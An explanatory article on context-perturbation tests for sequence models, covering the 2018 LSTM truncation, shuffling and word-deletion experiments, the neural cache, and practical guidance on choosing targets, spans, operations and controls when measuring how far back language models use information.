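# Context-perturbation tests: measuring how far back sequence models use information

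## What it means for a sequence model to use distant context

A sequence model takes an ordered series of items and estimates, at each step, what comes next. In a language model the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words; *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the rate at about 1.33 tokens per English word. The tokens before the one being predicted are its context, and a commercial model may now accept a million of them. The number that affect the prediction can't be determined from the model's specifications. A context-perturbation test investigates this by changing part of the earlier text, leaving the rest unchanged, and recording how much the model's predictions or internal activations change.

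### Loss and perplexity

At each step a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The token that actually comes next is the target token, and the chain rule of probability turns the single predictions into a score for a whole text:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product divided by the number of targets:

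$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

Suppose a story names its captain, Ruiz, then describes the weather for 800 tokens, and then continues "They thanked Captain Ruiz". A model gives these four words, each a single token, probabilities of 0.25, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.01, the average loss is 1.15 nats per token and the perplexity is 3.16. If the early passage with the name is deleted, the probability of "Ruiz" drops from 0.8 to 0.05, while the other three probabilities don't change. The loss on "Ruiz" rises by 2.77 nats, the average over the four tokens rises by 0.69, and the perplexity doubles to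 6.32. Over a thousand targets with no other change, the same drop would add less than 0.003 nats to the average loss, or about 0.3% to the perplexity. For small changes, a difference of 0.01 nats in average loss changes the perplexity by about 1%.

### How three architectures carry information forward

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was a standard language model before transformers displaced it. It keeps a fixed-length vector, called its state, which it updates after every token. It uses three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token and its own previous output. The forget gate multiplies the old state entry by entry, the input gate scales the new information added to it, and the output gate sets how much of the result is passed on to the prediction. A word from 500 tokens back can affect the next prediction only through the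 information about it that remains after 500 updates.

A transformer keeps separate vectors for each earlier position, so a distant word does not have to survive inside one running summary. The component that fetches information from those positions is the attention head. It compares a query vector $q$ from the current position with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ within its reach, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

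$$a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $v_j$ is a third vector, the value, which holds what position $j$ has to contribute. A transformer has many heads in each layer and many layers on top of one another. With full attention a token 5,000 positions back is a single step away, but the stored keys and values take up more memory with every token. Some designs cap that cost with a sliding window, in which each layer attends only to the most recent few thousand positions.

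State-space models such as Mamba return to a fixed-size state, which is divided into many channels. At each token, every channel multiplies its contents by a decay factor between 0 and 1, then adds something from the new input. Mamba computes the factor from the input, so the rate of forgetting depends on the text as well as the channel. In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) mapped the channels of a small Mamba model trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens. In most channels, a token's influence died out after a short stretch, but in others it lasted the whole training length.

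Many recent models mix these parts. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, and Meta's Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three sliding-window layers followed by one full-attention layer. The components of such a model differ in how far back they use information.

### Accepted, connected, registered, useful

Claims about how far back a model reaches tend to run together four different quantities.

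The easiest measure to look up is the context window, the number of tokens a model accepts. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A million tokens is about 27 copies of *The Old Man and the Sea*. An LSTM has no such limit. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) gave an LSTM all the preceding words of the test text and found that it used about 200.

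A token can affect an output only if some chain of computations connects the two. Under full attention, every earlier token has such a connection. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) derives the limit for a sliding window. A window of $W$ positions includes the current one, so a single layer can move information forward by at most $W-1$ positions. Each further layer can add the same distance, so after $L$ layers the farthest connected token lies $L(W-1)$ positions back. For Mistral 7B v0.1, which has 32 layers and a window of 4,096, that is 131,040 tokens. DeLise and Cromelin call this a statement about possible causal dependence and leave open whether any useful information travels that far. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that the practical reach of stacked windows grows much more slowly with depth than the formula suggests, and is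 biased towards recent tokens.

A connected token may change the model's activations without improving its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had picked the wrong answer out of roughly fifty candidates. In one condition, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations, found the right answer in 73.9% of those trials, where chance is about 2%. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) similarly found that probes could locate the important passage in a long input even when the model's response did not use it.

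Most people mean something stricter by "use", namely that the distant tokens improve the prediction, so the loss is lower with them than without them. Distant text can also change the prediction for the worse. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context and asked for the code at the end. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, surrounding the statement with 32,000 tokens of random numbers raised the loss by a median of 0.004 nats compared with the statement alone. Filling the same positions with statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, raised it by 4.76 nats, making the right code more than a hundred times less probable.

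To improve a prediction, a token must be in the input, have a path to the output and change some activation, but meeting these conditions does not guarantee an improvement.

The developers of Mistral 7B v0.1 list a context length of 8,192 tokens, and its architecture allows information to travel about 131,000 tokens, but in one test the model retrieved information over a much shorter distance. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) hid a five-digit key in repetitive filler and asked the model to write it out. The model succeeded in all 72 trials with the key within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 trials with the key 4,098 or more tokens away. They then switched off the sliding window and kept the same weights. In 8,000-token prompts, the model retrieved the key at every distance they tried, which indicates that the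 attention mask caused the earlier failures. In prompts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, however, the model without its window failed every trial, including those with the key only about 1,650 tokens back.

Later positions can relay information about a token that has dropped out of a sliding window, at least over short distances. DeLise and Cromelin tested an instruction-tuned version of the same model, with a window of only 512 positions, by checking which of four candidate codes it ranked highest. Just after the code moved out of reach of direct attention, the model still chose correctly in 97% of trials, against 25% by chance. Muse Glimmer scored 100%, while a small Qwen model scored 32%. It is unclear why Kannekanti and colleagues found no trace of this. Their task was harder, since a faint preference for the right code is enough to win a four-way choice but probably not enough to write out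 five digits in order. The window sizes and the training also differed.

### What window sizes and attention weights leave open

The size of a model's context window doesn't show how much of that context the model uses. A lookup table that predicts each token from the one immediately before it can accept a text of any length, but it uses only one token of context. Real models are far less extreme, but accepting a million tokens doesn't show that they use a million tokens either. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that more context is not automatically better and that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

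Attention weights come from inside the computation, but they don't show by themselves how much a distant token contributes, because a head's output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose a head at position 5,001 puts a weight of 0.7 on the first token of the text and 0.3 on the token just before the current one. Its average attention distance is about 3,500 tokens, so someone might report it as a long-range head. If the first token's value vector is one-fifth as long as the neighbour's, however, the first token contributes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the neighbour 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the first token supplies less than a third of the combined length despite having most of the weight.

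This pattern is common. Because the weights have to sum to one, a head with nothing relevant to fetch must still put its weight somewhere, and transformers tend to put it on the first few tokens, called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often draws the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the value vectors in five open models and found the one at the sink 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one. In many models the first token is also a fixed start marker with nothing before it, so its value vector is the same for every text and carries no information about the story.

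Sinks still affect a model's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero and found that the outputs of some heads changed direction. It interprets this as a sign that sinks suppress other information. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) recounts that performance collapses when a sliding window moves past the first few tokens, even though those tokens carry no relevant meaning. An experimenter who drops them from a model's memory will see a large effect and could easily mistake it for evidence that the model uses distant content.

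Attention weights can still be informative when the experimenter knows which tokens hold the answer. Liu recorded how much attention selected heads gave to the hidden statement in 126,473 trials across five models. The logarithm of that attention explained 35 to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of the context length explained only 2 to 8%. Liu did not intervene on the attention, though, and describes the result as predictive, not causal.

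### Changing the distant text and measuring the difference

An intervention on the text avoids these problems. Split the context into a near part and a far part, and compute the loss on the same target twice:

$$\Delta=\text{loss}(\text{target}\mid\text{altered far part},\ \text{near part})-\text{loss}(\text{target}\mid\text{original far part},\ \text{near part}).$$

A positive $\Delta$, averaged over many targets, means the model predicted better with the original far text than with the altered text, and a negative average means it predicted worse. What the test measures depends on the alteration. Truncation, which removes everything beyond a chosen distance, tests whether the far text helps at all, while shuffling the far text tests whether its order helps. Changing only the name in the early passage of the Captain Ruiz story to "Okafor" tests the effect of a single fact.

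Truncating the context at a series of distances gives the effective context size, which is the shortest recent context whose loss is nearly as low as that of the full context. Khandelwal and colleagues allowed a difference of 1 to 2% in perplexity. If the loss never levels off, a tolerance of 2% and one of 0.1% can give very different effective sizes, and it may not level off. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the loss of four open models on web text was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, or somewhat over 2,000 tokens. The loss seemed to reach a plateau only on poems.

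Their measurement also shows why the target has to stay fixed. They averaged the loss at each position in a text, so predictions with more context also came later in the text. Part of the decline in loss could come from later passages being easier to predict. Scoring the same target with both a short and a long context rules this out.

A $\Delta$ near zero doesn't always mean that a model has a poor memory. If the captain's name also occurs 20 tokens before the target, changing the early mention will have little effect on any model, however good its memory. A large $\Delta$ can also occur when the model has lost no useful text. When Liu hid the random numbers from attention but left the position numbering unchanged, the loss rose by 1.20 nats, although the same numbers barely raised it when they were visible. Hiding them left long gaps in the input's positions, unlike anything the model had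 seen in training. A rise in loss therefore doesn't by itself measure usable information, which is the reduction in loss that the best model of a given class can get from an input.

The same comparison can be made inside the network by recording the output of one component, instead of the loss, on the original and altered text. The component can be a single unit (one number in an activation vector), an attention head, or one channel of a state-space model. A difference in its output shows that the distant text affects the component, but not that the component helps the prediction. To test that, the experimenter also has to disable the component and check whether the loss rises and whether changing the distant text then affects the loss less than before.

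## The 2018 LSTM experiment: truncating, shuffling and dropping distant words

By early 2017 there were signs that LSTM language models made poor use of distant text. Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, let an LSTM attend to its own earlier outputs and found that it attended mainly to the last five. A simpler network that combined only its last three outputs did about as well, with a perplexity of 75.9 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 75.8 for the best attention model. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, cut an LSTM's perplexity on another Wikipedia dataset from 99.3 to 68.9 by adding a cache of the last 2,000 words, so the older text evidently held information that the LSTM alone had not used.

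Neither result shows how far back an LSTM's own memory reaches, because each output summarizes everything before it. A network that attends to only five outputs could still be using information from hundreds of tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues measured the distance directly by perturbing the context, and presented the work at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Melbourne in July 2018.

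### The model and the texts

The experiment used the network that Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) describe in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*. This network had set record perplexities on both of the experiment's datasets. It has three layers with 1,150 units in each hidden layer, and 24 or 33 million parameters depending on the vocabulary. During training, the error signal travels back through only about 70 tokens at a time, although the network's state carries over from one stretch of text to the next.

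One dataset was the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles with 0.9 million training tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Its standard version has no capital letters or punctuation. The other was WikiText-2, which has 2.1 million training tokens of Wikipedia text, keeps capitals and punctuation, and has a vocabulary of 33,000. Both datasets use whole words as tokens and replace any word outside the vocabulary with a single "unknown" token.

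Khandelwal and colleagues trained three copies of the model from different random seeds and averaged the results. They reported losses on the development sets of the Penn Treebank (73,760 tokens of news) and WikiText-2 (217,646 tokens of Wikipedia), and confirmed that the test sets gave consistent results. For the baseline, they gave the model all the preceding text in the set. Its perplexity was 59.07 on the Penn Treebank and 67.29 on WikiText-2.

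Khandelwal and colleagues applied every perturbation only at test time because they wanted to find out what an LSTM uses after ordinary training. Training it on shuffled or shortened text would have produced a different model. The altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model as well as less informative, so the researchers treat each measured rise in loss as an upper bound on the effect of the lost information.

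### Where the loss levels off

The simplest perturbation is truncation. Write $c_{a:b}$ for the part of the context that runs from $a$ to $b$ tokens before the target. For a target at position $t$, truncation makes the change

$$c_{1:t-1}\;\longrightarrow\;c_{1:n},$$

which keeps the most recent $n$ tokens and discards the rest. Khandelwal and colleagues varied $n$ from 5 to 1,000 and left out targets with fewer than $n$ tokens before them.

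The loss fell gradually as $n$ grew. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value at about 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and about 250 on WikiText-2. The often-quoted figure of 200 is the average of the two. On WikiText-2, a 1% increase raises perplexity from 67.29 to 67.96. At 13 tokens, perplexity was still 25% above its full-context value, though Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, got within about 8% by training an LSTM on contexts that short.

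Both effective sizes are well beyond the 70 tokens through which the error signal travelled in training. The LSTM learned to keep information for longer than that, presumably because whatever helps it retain information about a word for 70 steps also helps it do so for 150.

Khandelwal and colleagues then retrained the model, changing one setting at a time: the number of steps the error signal travels back, the dropout rate (the share of units disabled at random during training), the size of the hidden state, the number of layers and the size of the word vectors. These changes raised or lowered overall perplexity, but its dependence on context length stayed the same, so the figure of 200 was not specific to one configuration.

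The effective context size may still depend partly on the texts. Penn Treebank articles average roughly 500 tokens, so much of the text several hundred tokens before a target belongs to a different article, and even a better model would probably gain little from it. WikiText-2 articles are several times longer, and the effective context size was larger there.

The average also combines very different results for different target words. Khandelwal and colleagues grouped the targets by their frequency in the training set. Context beyond the last 50 tokens made no difference to the loss on words that occurred at least 800 times, but more than 200 tokens mattered for rarer words. Distant context also affected the loss on nouns and verbs, while only the last 10 tokens mattered for determiners such as "the" and "a". This makes sense because the grammar of the current phrase largely determines whether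 an article comes next, while the choice of noun depends on what the text is about.

### Shuffling the words, then replacing them

Truncation gives the distance at which text stops helping, but not what the model retains from the text within that distance. To test whether it retains word order, Khandelwal and colleagues limited the context to 300 tokens, comfortably more than the effective size, and rearranged part of it:

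$$c_{1:n}\;\longrightarrow\;c_{1:s_1},\;\rho(c_{s_1+1:s_2}),\;c_{s_2+1:n}.$$

Here $n$ is 300, $\rho$ either shuffles or reverses its input, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ mark the near and far ends of the stretch it rearranges.

In the local version, $s_2=s_1+20$, so the rearranged stretch was always 20 tokens long, about the length of an average sentence in these datasets. Moving the stretch back through the context showed where order within a sentence stops mattering. Rearrangement raised the loss sharply within the most recent 20 tokens and had a negligible effect farther back.

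The global version set $s_2=300$, so everything beyond $s_1$ was rearranged together. Shuffling or reversing these words stopped affecting the loss once $s_1$ reached 50 tokens.

The two boundaries differ because a global shuffle moves words much farther than a local one. With $s_1=30$, the local version scrambles tokens 31 to 50, so no word moves more than 19 places. The global version scrambles tokens 31 to 300, so a word from the sentence before last can end up 250 tokens farther away. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that word order matters within the most recent sentence, and that sentence order matters for the two or three sentences before it. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) found no such cutoff in large transformers, where order still helped nearly 1,000 tokens back.

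The shuffling result could mean that the LSTM retains the distant words but not their order, or that it retains nothing from that far back. Shuffling alone can't distinguish the two, because the loss would stay the same in either case.

To settle this, Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the same stretch of context with a randomly chosen sequence of the same length from the training set, instead of shuffling it. Replacement raised the loss, though it would have been as harmless as shuffling if the LSTM had retained nothing from beyond 50 tokens. Both changes preserve the context's length and the recent words, but only shuffling keeps the original distant words. The gap between the two losses therefore shows that the identity of the distant words matters even though their order does not.

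The size of that gap is harder to interpret, because part of the rise could come from the replacement text misleading the model. A random passage of Wikipedia is usually about a different topic, and a paragraph on battleships may raise the probability of naval words in an article about a singer. The truncation results show that the original words do help, however, because cutting the context to 50 tokens raises perplexity by more than the 1% seen at 150 or 250.

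From this, Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the LSTM represents distant text "only as a rough semantic field or topic". The shuffling and replacement tests alone support a slightly weaker conclusion, since a model that stored an unordered list of particular words could produce the same results. Their remaining experiments provide evidence on whether the LSTM stores such a list or something vaguer.

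### Which distant words matter

If distant text serves as a rough indication of topic, the words that carry the topic should matter most. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by deleting words by part of speech:

$$c_{1:n}\;\longrightarrow\;c_{1:s_1},\;f_y(c_{s_1+1:n}).$$

The function $f_y$ removes every word of type $y$ from the stretch it receives. The deletions began 5, 20 or 100 tokens before the target and extended back through the rest of the 300-token context, so "dropping content words at 5 tokens" means dropping all content words from that point back.

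Content words here are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and function words are everything else. The sentence "The old captain steered the ship toward the harbour before the storm" has six of each. Removing the function words leaves "old captain steered ship harbour storm", which is still clearly about a voyage, while removing the content words leaves "the the toward the before the".

Deleting words also shortens the context and brings the older words closer to the target. These changes could raise the loss no matter which words were deleted, so each experiment had a control that deleted the same number of words at random.

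On the Penn Treebank, dropping all content words from 5 tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, or 0.50 nats, while dropping the same number of random words raised it by 17%, or 0.16 nats. Dropping all function words raised perplexity by about 15%, close to the effect of deleting that many random words. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute this increase to lost grammar, since function words hold together the sentence the model is predicting. When the deletions began 20 tokens back, only dropping content words had a sizeable effect.

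This fits both a topic summary and an unordered list of particular words that leaves out words like "the".

### Copying a word from nearby and from far away

Many of the words in an article have already occurred in it. A model may predict a repeated word because it has retained that particular word, or because it has retained the general subject, which makes the word likely. Khandelwal and colleagues looked at repeated words to decide between these two possibilities.

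They divided the targets into those that also occurred within the last 50 tokens, those that occurred earlier but only beyond 50 tokens, and those that did not occur in the context at all. They then compared two perturbations of a 300-token context. One removed everything beyond the last 50 tokens. The other removed only the earlier occurrences of the target word and left the rest of the text alone. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity rose as follows:

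| Where the target word also occurred | Everything beyond 50 tokens removed | Only the target word's earlier occurrences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Within the last 50 tokens | about 3.5% | almost 9% |
| Only beyond 50 tokens | 12% | 2% |

When the word being predicted had already occurred nearby, those occurrences mattered more than all the distant text combined. The LSTM seems to have retained the specific word and reproduced it. For words that had occurred only far away, deleting those occurrences barely changed the prediction, while deleting all the distant text, including them, hurt it six times as much. Most of the 12% effect must therefore come from the other distant words.

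Removing the word the LSTM was about to predict from the distant context did little harm. This is the best evidence that the LSTM keeps a summary of the distant topic rather than a list of particular words. Removing one word among 300 can have a measurable effect, since removing a single nearby word made predictions almost 9% worse.

Khandelwal and colleagues also checked whether deleting words did damage by making sentences ungrammatical. They instead replaced the earlier occurrences with the "unknown" token, or with another word of the same part of speech and similar frequency. For words available nearby, replacement raised perplexity by up to 14%, more than deletion had, so a wrong word in the recent text was worse than a missing one. For words available only far away, replacement made almost no difference, so substituting a noun 200 tokens back evidently did not disturb the model's summary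 of the distant text.

### What the neural cache adds

If an LSTM can't reproduce particular words from far back, a component that can should help most with those words. Grave and colleagues had attached such a component, a store of recent words called a neural cache, to their LSTM.

At each step the cache saves a pair: the LSTM's hidden state $h_i$, which summarises the text up to that point, and the word $w_{i+1}$ that came next. To make a new prediction from the current state $h_t$, it compares $h_t$ with every saved state and gives more weight to the words that followed similar ones:

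$$P_{\text{cache}}(w)\propto\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\mathbb{1}[w_{i+1}=w]\,\exp(\theta\,h_t^{\top}h_i).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the saved word is $w$ and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\theta$ controls how strongly similarity counts. At $\theta=0$ every saved word gets equal weight, and the cache simply measures how often each word has occurred recently. The final prediction is a weighted average of the cache and the LSTM:

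$$P(w)=(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{LSTM}}(w)+\lambda\,P_{\text{cache}}(w).$$

The cache requires no training. An experimenter adds it to a trained model and uses held-out text to choose $\theta$, $\lambda$ and the number of saved words.

Suppose an LSTM no longer retains Captain Ruiz's name and gives "Ruiz" a probability of only 0.05. The cache holds "Ruiz" twice, with similarity scores $\theta h_t^{\top}h_i$ of 2 and 1, and "storm" once, with a score of 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the cache gives "Ruiz" a probability of 10.11/11.11, or 0.91. With $\lambda=0.1$, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.136, and the loss on the name falls from 3.00 to 2.00 nats.

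A word that isn't in the cache gets no probability from the second term, so its total probability is multiplied by $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value Merity and colleagues chose for the Penn Treebank, this adds 0.105 nats to the loss on each such word.

Khandelwal and colleagues compared their LSTM with and without a cache, this time giving it all the preceding text. The cache held 500 words for the Penn Treebank and 3,875 for WikiText-2, close to the average article length in each dataset. For words that also occurred within the last 50 tokens, perplexity was 22% higher without the cache on the Penn Treebank and 32% higher on WikiText-2. For words that occurred only farther back, it was 28% and 53% higher. The cache helped most with these distant words, which the LSTM had not seemed to copy in the deletion experiment.

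The cache made predictions worse for words that had not occurred before, which were about 36% of the words in the Penn Treebank and 20% in WikiText-2. In the examples that Khandelwal and colleagues examined, the cache concentrated its probability on one word when it succeeded and spread it over many words when the target wasn't available to copy. They suggested letting the model ignore the cache in the second case.

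Merity and colleagues found that the cache helped with some words much more than others. In the WikiText-2 development set, the name "Meridian" occurs 161 times, and the cache lowered the loss on it by an average of 6.6 nats. On "the", which occurs 12,481 times, the cache raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats. Overall, the cache lowered the test perplexity of their LSTM from 65.8 to 52.0.

The effective context size of 200 tokens marks where the truncation curve levels off because the LSTM stops benefiting from more text, but text much further back can still be informative. Enlarging the cache from 100 to 2,000 words lowered the WikiText-2 perplexity of Grave and colleagues' LSTM from 81.6 to 68.9, so text well beyond 200 tokens contained a good deal of useful information.

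### Limits, and a parallel test on dialogue

Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully separate the model's behaviour from properties of the language it was predicting. Vocabulary size and the amount of training data may also affect the results. To reduce this problem, they chose two datasets that differ in subject, style and structure. They proposed repeating the tests on other kinds of model and in other languages. They measured effects only token by token and left interactions between sentences for later work.

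In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) objected to using the effective context size to compare models. A model that already predicts well from a short context has less to gain from a long one, so it can appear to have a shorter memory than a worse model. They proposed measuring each model's gain against the best short-context result in a group of models with the same parameter budget. By this measure, an LSTM used 200 words of context when they included all predictions, in line with the 2018 figure, and 400 when they included only the hardest tenth. Their own model, a transformer that reuses stored activations from earlier segments, used 700 and 900 words, respectively.

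Khandelwal and colleagues had noted that their method is not specific to LSTMs. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, applied it to models that generate the next turn of a conversation. They tried ten perturbations of the history on four datasets, again only at test time, and most changed perplexity very little. On a dataset of everyday conversations, a small two-layer transformer had a perplexity of 28.73. Shuffling the words within every earlier turn added only 0.15, while removing all but the last turn added 3.28. The transformer's predictions therefore depended on the earlier turns but hardly on the word order within them, even in the turn it was answering. The 2018 LSTM had been highly sensitive to word order in such recent context. For an LSTM tested on the same conversations, shuffling the words raised perplexity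 by 3.37.

Some effects were large. On a synthetic restaurant-booking dataset, where the conversations follow a fixed pattern, shuffling the turns raised one LSTM's perplexity from 1.28 to about 45, while the transformer's rose by only 0.38.

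## How to build a context-perturbation test

To test whether a model uses text from 500 tokens back, an experimenter has to choose which predictions to score, which stretch of text to alter, and how to alter it. The experiment also needs controls and error bars, because altering distant text often changes the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat.

### Choosing the targets

Every condition has to score the same target tokens. Barenholtz took a 30-token stretch from the midpoint of each document and scored it with context lengths from 0 to 1,024 tokens. Documents too short for the longest context should be removed before the test starts, because dropping them only from the long-context conditions would make the targets differ between conditions.

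The usual evaluation of a language model breaks this rule. It cuts the text into non-overlapping blocks and scores every token in each block, so the first token has no context and the last has almost a full block. Suppose a model uses only the last 200 tokens. In blocks of 512 tokens, 39% of the targets have fewer than 200 tokens of context, while in blocks of 1,024 only 20% do. The average loss therefore falls as the blocks get longer, and the model seems to benefit from text 1,000 tokens back even though it uses only the last 200.

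Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* by scoring only ten tokens near the end of each input of up to 8,192 tokens. They tested the Routing Transformer, a model built for long inputs, on books published before 1919. Its perplexity was 35.2 with their procedure and 36.3 with its developers' procedure. This 0.03-nat difference is as large as many of the effects a perturbation test must detect.

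It helps to first plot the loss on unaltered text by position and by document. Sun and colleagues found that the Routing Transformer predicted the end of each input unusually badly, so they left out the last 40 tokens. They also removed one of their 50 books, an edition of *The Canterbury Tales* with notes mixed into the verse. That book accounted for most of the roughly 10-point gap between validation and test perplexity.

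### Choosing the span

The next choice is how much recent text to leave unchanged. An open-ended test alters all the text beyond a chosen distance from the target, so it measures the combined value of that text. A band test alters only the text between two distances, such as 257 to 512 tokens back. It shows which distances the value comes from, but it can miss information that is repeated in another band.

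The influence of a single token falls with distance, so it makes sense to double the distance from one band boundary to the next, as Barenholtz did. Farther bands then contain more tokens, so comparing bands requires dividing each change in loss by the band's width. Barenholtz plotted each result at the geometric mean of the band's two ends, which is 362 tokens for a band from 256 to 512. Shuffling means little when a span has only one or two tokens, so Barenholtz excluded distances below 10 tokens.

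### Choosing the operation

The table applies the main operations to an invented far span: "Captain Ruiz sailed from Lima. A sudden storm broke the main mast."

| Operation | Result | Destroys | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate | (nothing) | The whole span | Only the near text |
| Shuffle words | mast. storm from the Ruiz sudden A Lima. main sailed broke Captain | All word order | Which words occur, and how often |
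| Shuffle trigrams (groups of three words) | the main mast. Captain Ruiz sailed sudden storm broke from Lima. A | Order beyond three words | Most pairs of neighbours |
| Shuffle words within sentences | Lima. from Ruiz sailed Captain broke the mast. A main storm sudden | Grammar | Which words share a sentence, and sentence order |
| Shuffle sentences | A sudden storm broke the main mast. Captain Ruiz sailed from Lima. | The sequence of events | Each sentence |
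| Reverse words | mast. main the broke storm sudden A Lima. from sailed Ruiz Captain | Direction, and each word's distance from the target | Which words are neighbours |
| Replace with unrelated text | The council approved the budget. Its members then discussed new parking fees. | All the original content | Length and fluency |
| Replace with same-topic text | The crew loaded water and salt. Two sailors repaired the torn sail. | Particular names and events | Topic, style, length and fluency |
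| Delete a word class (here, all but nouns) | Captain Ruiz Lima storm mast | Grammar and actions | People, places and things |
| Swap one word | Captain Okafor sailed from Lima. A sudden storm broke the main mast. | One fact | Everything else |

O'Connor and Andreas (2021) tested the fullest set of these alterations in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, training a separate model on each kind of altered text. For the same-topic replacement, they used the 512 tokens just before the span in the same document. In other versions, they kept only named entities, only common words, or only rare words. The most frequent 2% of the vocabulary made up 80% of their text, so keeping only rare words shortens a passage far more than keeping only common words.

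Shuffles are most informative when run as a series, from mild to severe. If shuffling the sentences hardly changes the loss but shuffling all the words raises it, the useful order is that of words within sentences. Barenholtz made this comparison using intact, sentence-shuffled and fully shuffled versions of the same context. Reversing the span always produces the same text, so it needs only one run per target, but it also moves the words nearest the target to the far end of the span.

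In models that carry a state from one stretch of text to the next, cutting the visible text is not enough to truncate the context, because the state still holds information about what came before. *Whole-Piece Training for Symbolic Music Language Models via Full-Horizon Compressed Recurrence* (2026) resets the state at a chosen point and measures how much the loss on later tokens changes. Narrowing a transformer's attention window isn't equivalent to truncation either, because information can still travel beyond the window by passing through several layers (*Sliding-window beats linear attention*).

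Swapping one word is the most precise operation and the most useful for studying single units, but it usually changes the average loss very little.

### Adding controls

An operation that deletes words needs a control that deletes the same number at random, as in the 2018 experiment. Sun and colleagues tested whether the Routing Transformer retained particular words from thousands of tokens back. They compared the loss after removing distant words that would appear again among the targets with the loss after removing the same number of random words.

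The control for truncation is unrelated text of the same length. It should come from another document in the same collection, so that its style and vocabulary are familiar to the model.

Random operations also need repetition, because a single permutation may leave a useful phrase intact. Sun and colleagues averaged five runs of each operation. Barenholtz used one permutation per target, with a fixed random seed, then repeated the analysis on a smaller sample with 20 permutations per target. The main result did not change, but the fits became more stable. Repetition can help a lot when the random part of the measurement is noisy. On a coding benchmark of 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that averaging a model's repeated answers cut the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4% to between 1 and 2%.

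Another useful control is text in which distant context can't help. Barenholtz gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences of random tokens and found that its perplexity still fell as the context grew, in a curve much like the one for real language. Presumably the model needs some context to adjust its predictions to such strange text. The benefit of intact over shuffled context was close to zero at every distance, as it should be for random tokens. A falling truncation curve without a shuffled control is therefore weak evidence of long-range dependence.

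The opposite check is to add information that should help the model. Sun and colleagues pasted a copy of the target sequence into the earlier text. The model predicted the targets almost perfectly when the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but a copy more than 2,000 tokens back didn't help. A planted copy shows whether the test can detect distant information at all. If an exact copy doesn't lower the loss, the test can be expected to miss subtler effects at that distance too.

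### Separating order, identity and interference

Suppose that a test gives the following average losses. The numbers are invented.

| Far span | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.00 | 20.09 |
| Words shuffled | 3.02 | 20.49 |
| Removed | 3.08 | 21.76 |
| Replaced with unrelated text | 3.10 | 22.20 |

Removing the span costs 0.08 nats, which is its total value to the model. Shuffling keeps the words and destroys their order, so the comparison with the original gives the part due to order:

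$$3.02-3.00=0.02\ \text{nats}.$$

Going from the shuffled words to no words at all gives the part due to word identity:

$$3.08-3.02=0.06\ \text{nats}.$$

Unrelated text is worse than no text, and the difference is the harm done by misleading words, or interference:

$$3.10-3.08=0.02\ \text{nats}.$$

Losing word order raises perplexity by a factor of $e^{0.02}$, or 2.0%, losing word identity raises it by a factor of $e^{0.06}$, or 6.2%, and interference raises it by 2.0%. These factors multiply to the 10.5% increase from 20.09 to 22.20.

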